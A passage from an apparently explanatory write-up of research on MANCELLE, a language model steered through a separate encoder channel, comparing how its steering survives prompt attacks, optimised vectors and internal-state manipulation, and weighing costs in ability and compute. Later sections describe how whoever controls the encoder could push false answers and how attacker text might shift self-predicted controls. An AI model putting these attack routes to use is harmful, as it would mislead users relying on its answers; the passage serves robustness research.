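| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned for each theme | 1.03 | 1.57 | 54% | 24 of 29 | 41% |

An instruction in the prompt steered Qwen2.5 about as well as the controls steered MANCELLE, but another instruction in the prompt could usually cancel it. Pythia is the more useful comparison because it was fine-tuned on the same steered conversations as MANCELLE. It steered better than MANCELLE before the attacks and still scored higher after the proposed prompts (1.41 compared with 1.23). It scored lower than MANCELLE under the two stronger attacks, including the optimised vectors (0.56 compared with 1.06). The separate input therefore seems to matter most against stronger attacks.

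The protection covers only text input. MANCELLE's tokens also have vectors that feed directly into 14 of its layers. When attackers could also set those vectors freely, MANCELLE kept only 28% of its theme score. Attackers who could change the model's internal state during generation weakened MANCELLE's steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

For a fairer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained a smaller MANCELLE, with 412 million parameters, and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same data. MANCELLE's theme score was 1.51, compared with 0.93 for the best method that kept the ordinary model fluent. After the attacks, MANCELLE still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model at most 0.83. But the ordinary model had started from a lower score and kept about the same proportion of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the design makes steering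 stronger, but weaker evidence that it makes steering harder to undo.

### The price in ability and computing

On a combined score for knowledge, reasoning and code, where 0 is equivalent to guessing, the 3-billion-parameter MANCELLE scored 0.317 and Pythia scored 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the difference to MANCELLE seeing its training data almost ten times. But among the smaller models, MANCELLE scored 0.154 while an ordinary model trained on the same data scored 0.221, which casts doubt on that explanation. A third model with the same decoder as MANCELLE but no encoder scored 0.213, so the size of the decoder can't explain the gap either. The separate input, or the training needed to make the model use it, probably lowers performance.

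Labelling the data took only 5–10% of the compute for the larger model because the researchers reused the same labelled text repeatedly. If every document had been new, labelling would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining.

### Who controls the channel

A web page can't write to MANCELLE's encoder, but someone has to, and on a hosted service that could be the provider, the developer or the user. The design doesn't specify which of them should have access. This matters because the controls can affect a reply's claims as well as its theme. An older version of the model answered 92% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly when its controls came from text containing the right answers. The released version got 35% when it set its own controls. Someone with access to the encoder might be able to push the model towards a wrong answer in the same way. Since the weights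 are public, anyone who runs the model can set the controls.

The controls also can't yet replace instructions. They describe what a text is about or what it is like, whereas a user's request to summarise an email still enters the decoder as text, in the same sequence as the email. The attacks tested whether a theme survived, not whether the model obeyed an order hidden in a document. A channel that protected agents from prompt injection would have to carry the user's task, or at least information about whose instructions the model should follow. The model also mishandled simple negation, moving towards a theme when the one-sentence description said to avoid it. Reversing the controls for the theme worked much better.

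An attacker may also be able to exploit the controls that the model predicts itself. When nobody sets the controls, the decoder predicts them from the text so far, which may include an attacker's words. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect an attacker to need access to the model's weights. Their attacks hardly tested it because they used the highest steering strength, at which the chosen theme completely determines the controls for the reply. At half that strength, where the model's own predictions still contribute substantially, the theme score was only 0.37 even without an attack. A direct test would let the model predict the controls, add hostile text to the input, and measure how much the predicted controls change.

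Labelling could take less compute relative to pretraining when the new model is larger. The compute needed to label a document depends on Gemma's size, while the compute needed to train on it grows with the new model's size. If labelling takes half as much compute as pretraining at 3 billion parameters, it would take about a twentieth as much at 30 billion, provided the same 844 units were still detailed enough to be useful. The loss of ability is harder to predict, because the only matched comparison used models with about 400 million parameters.
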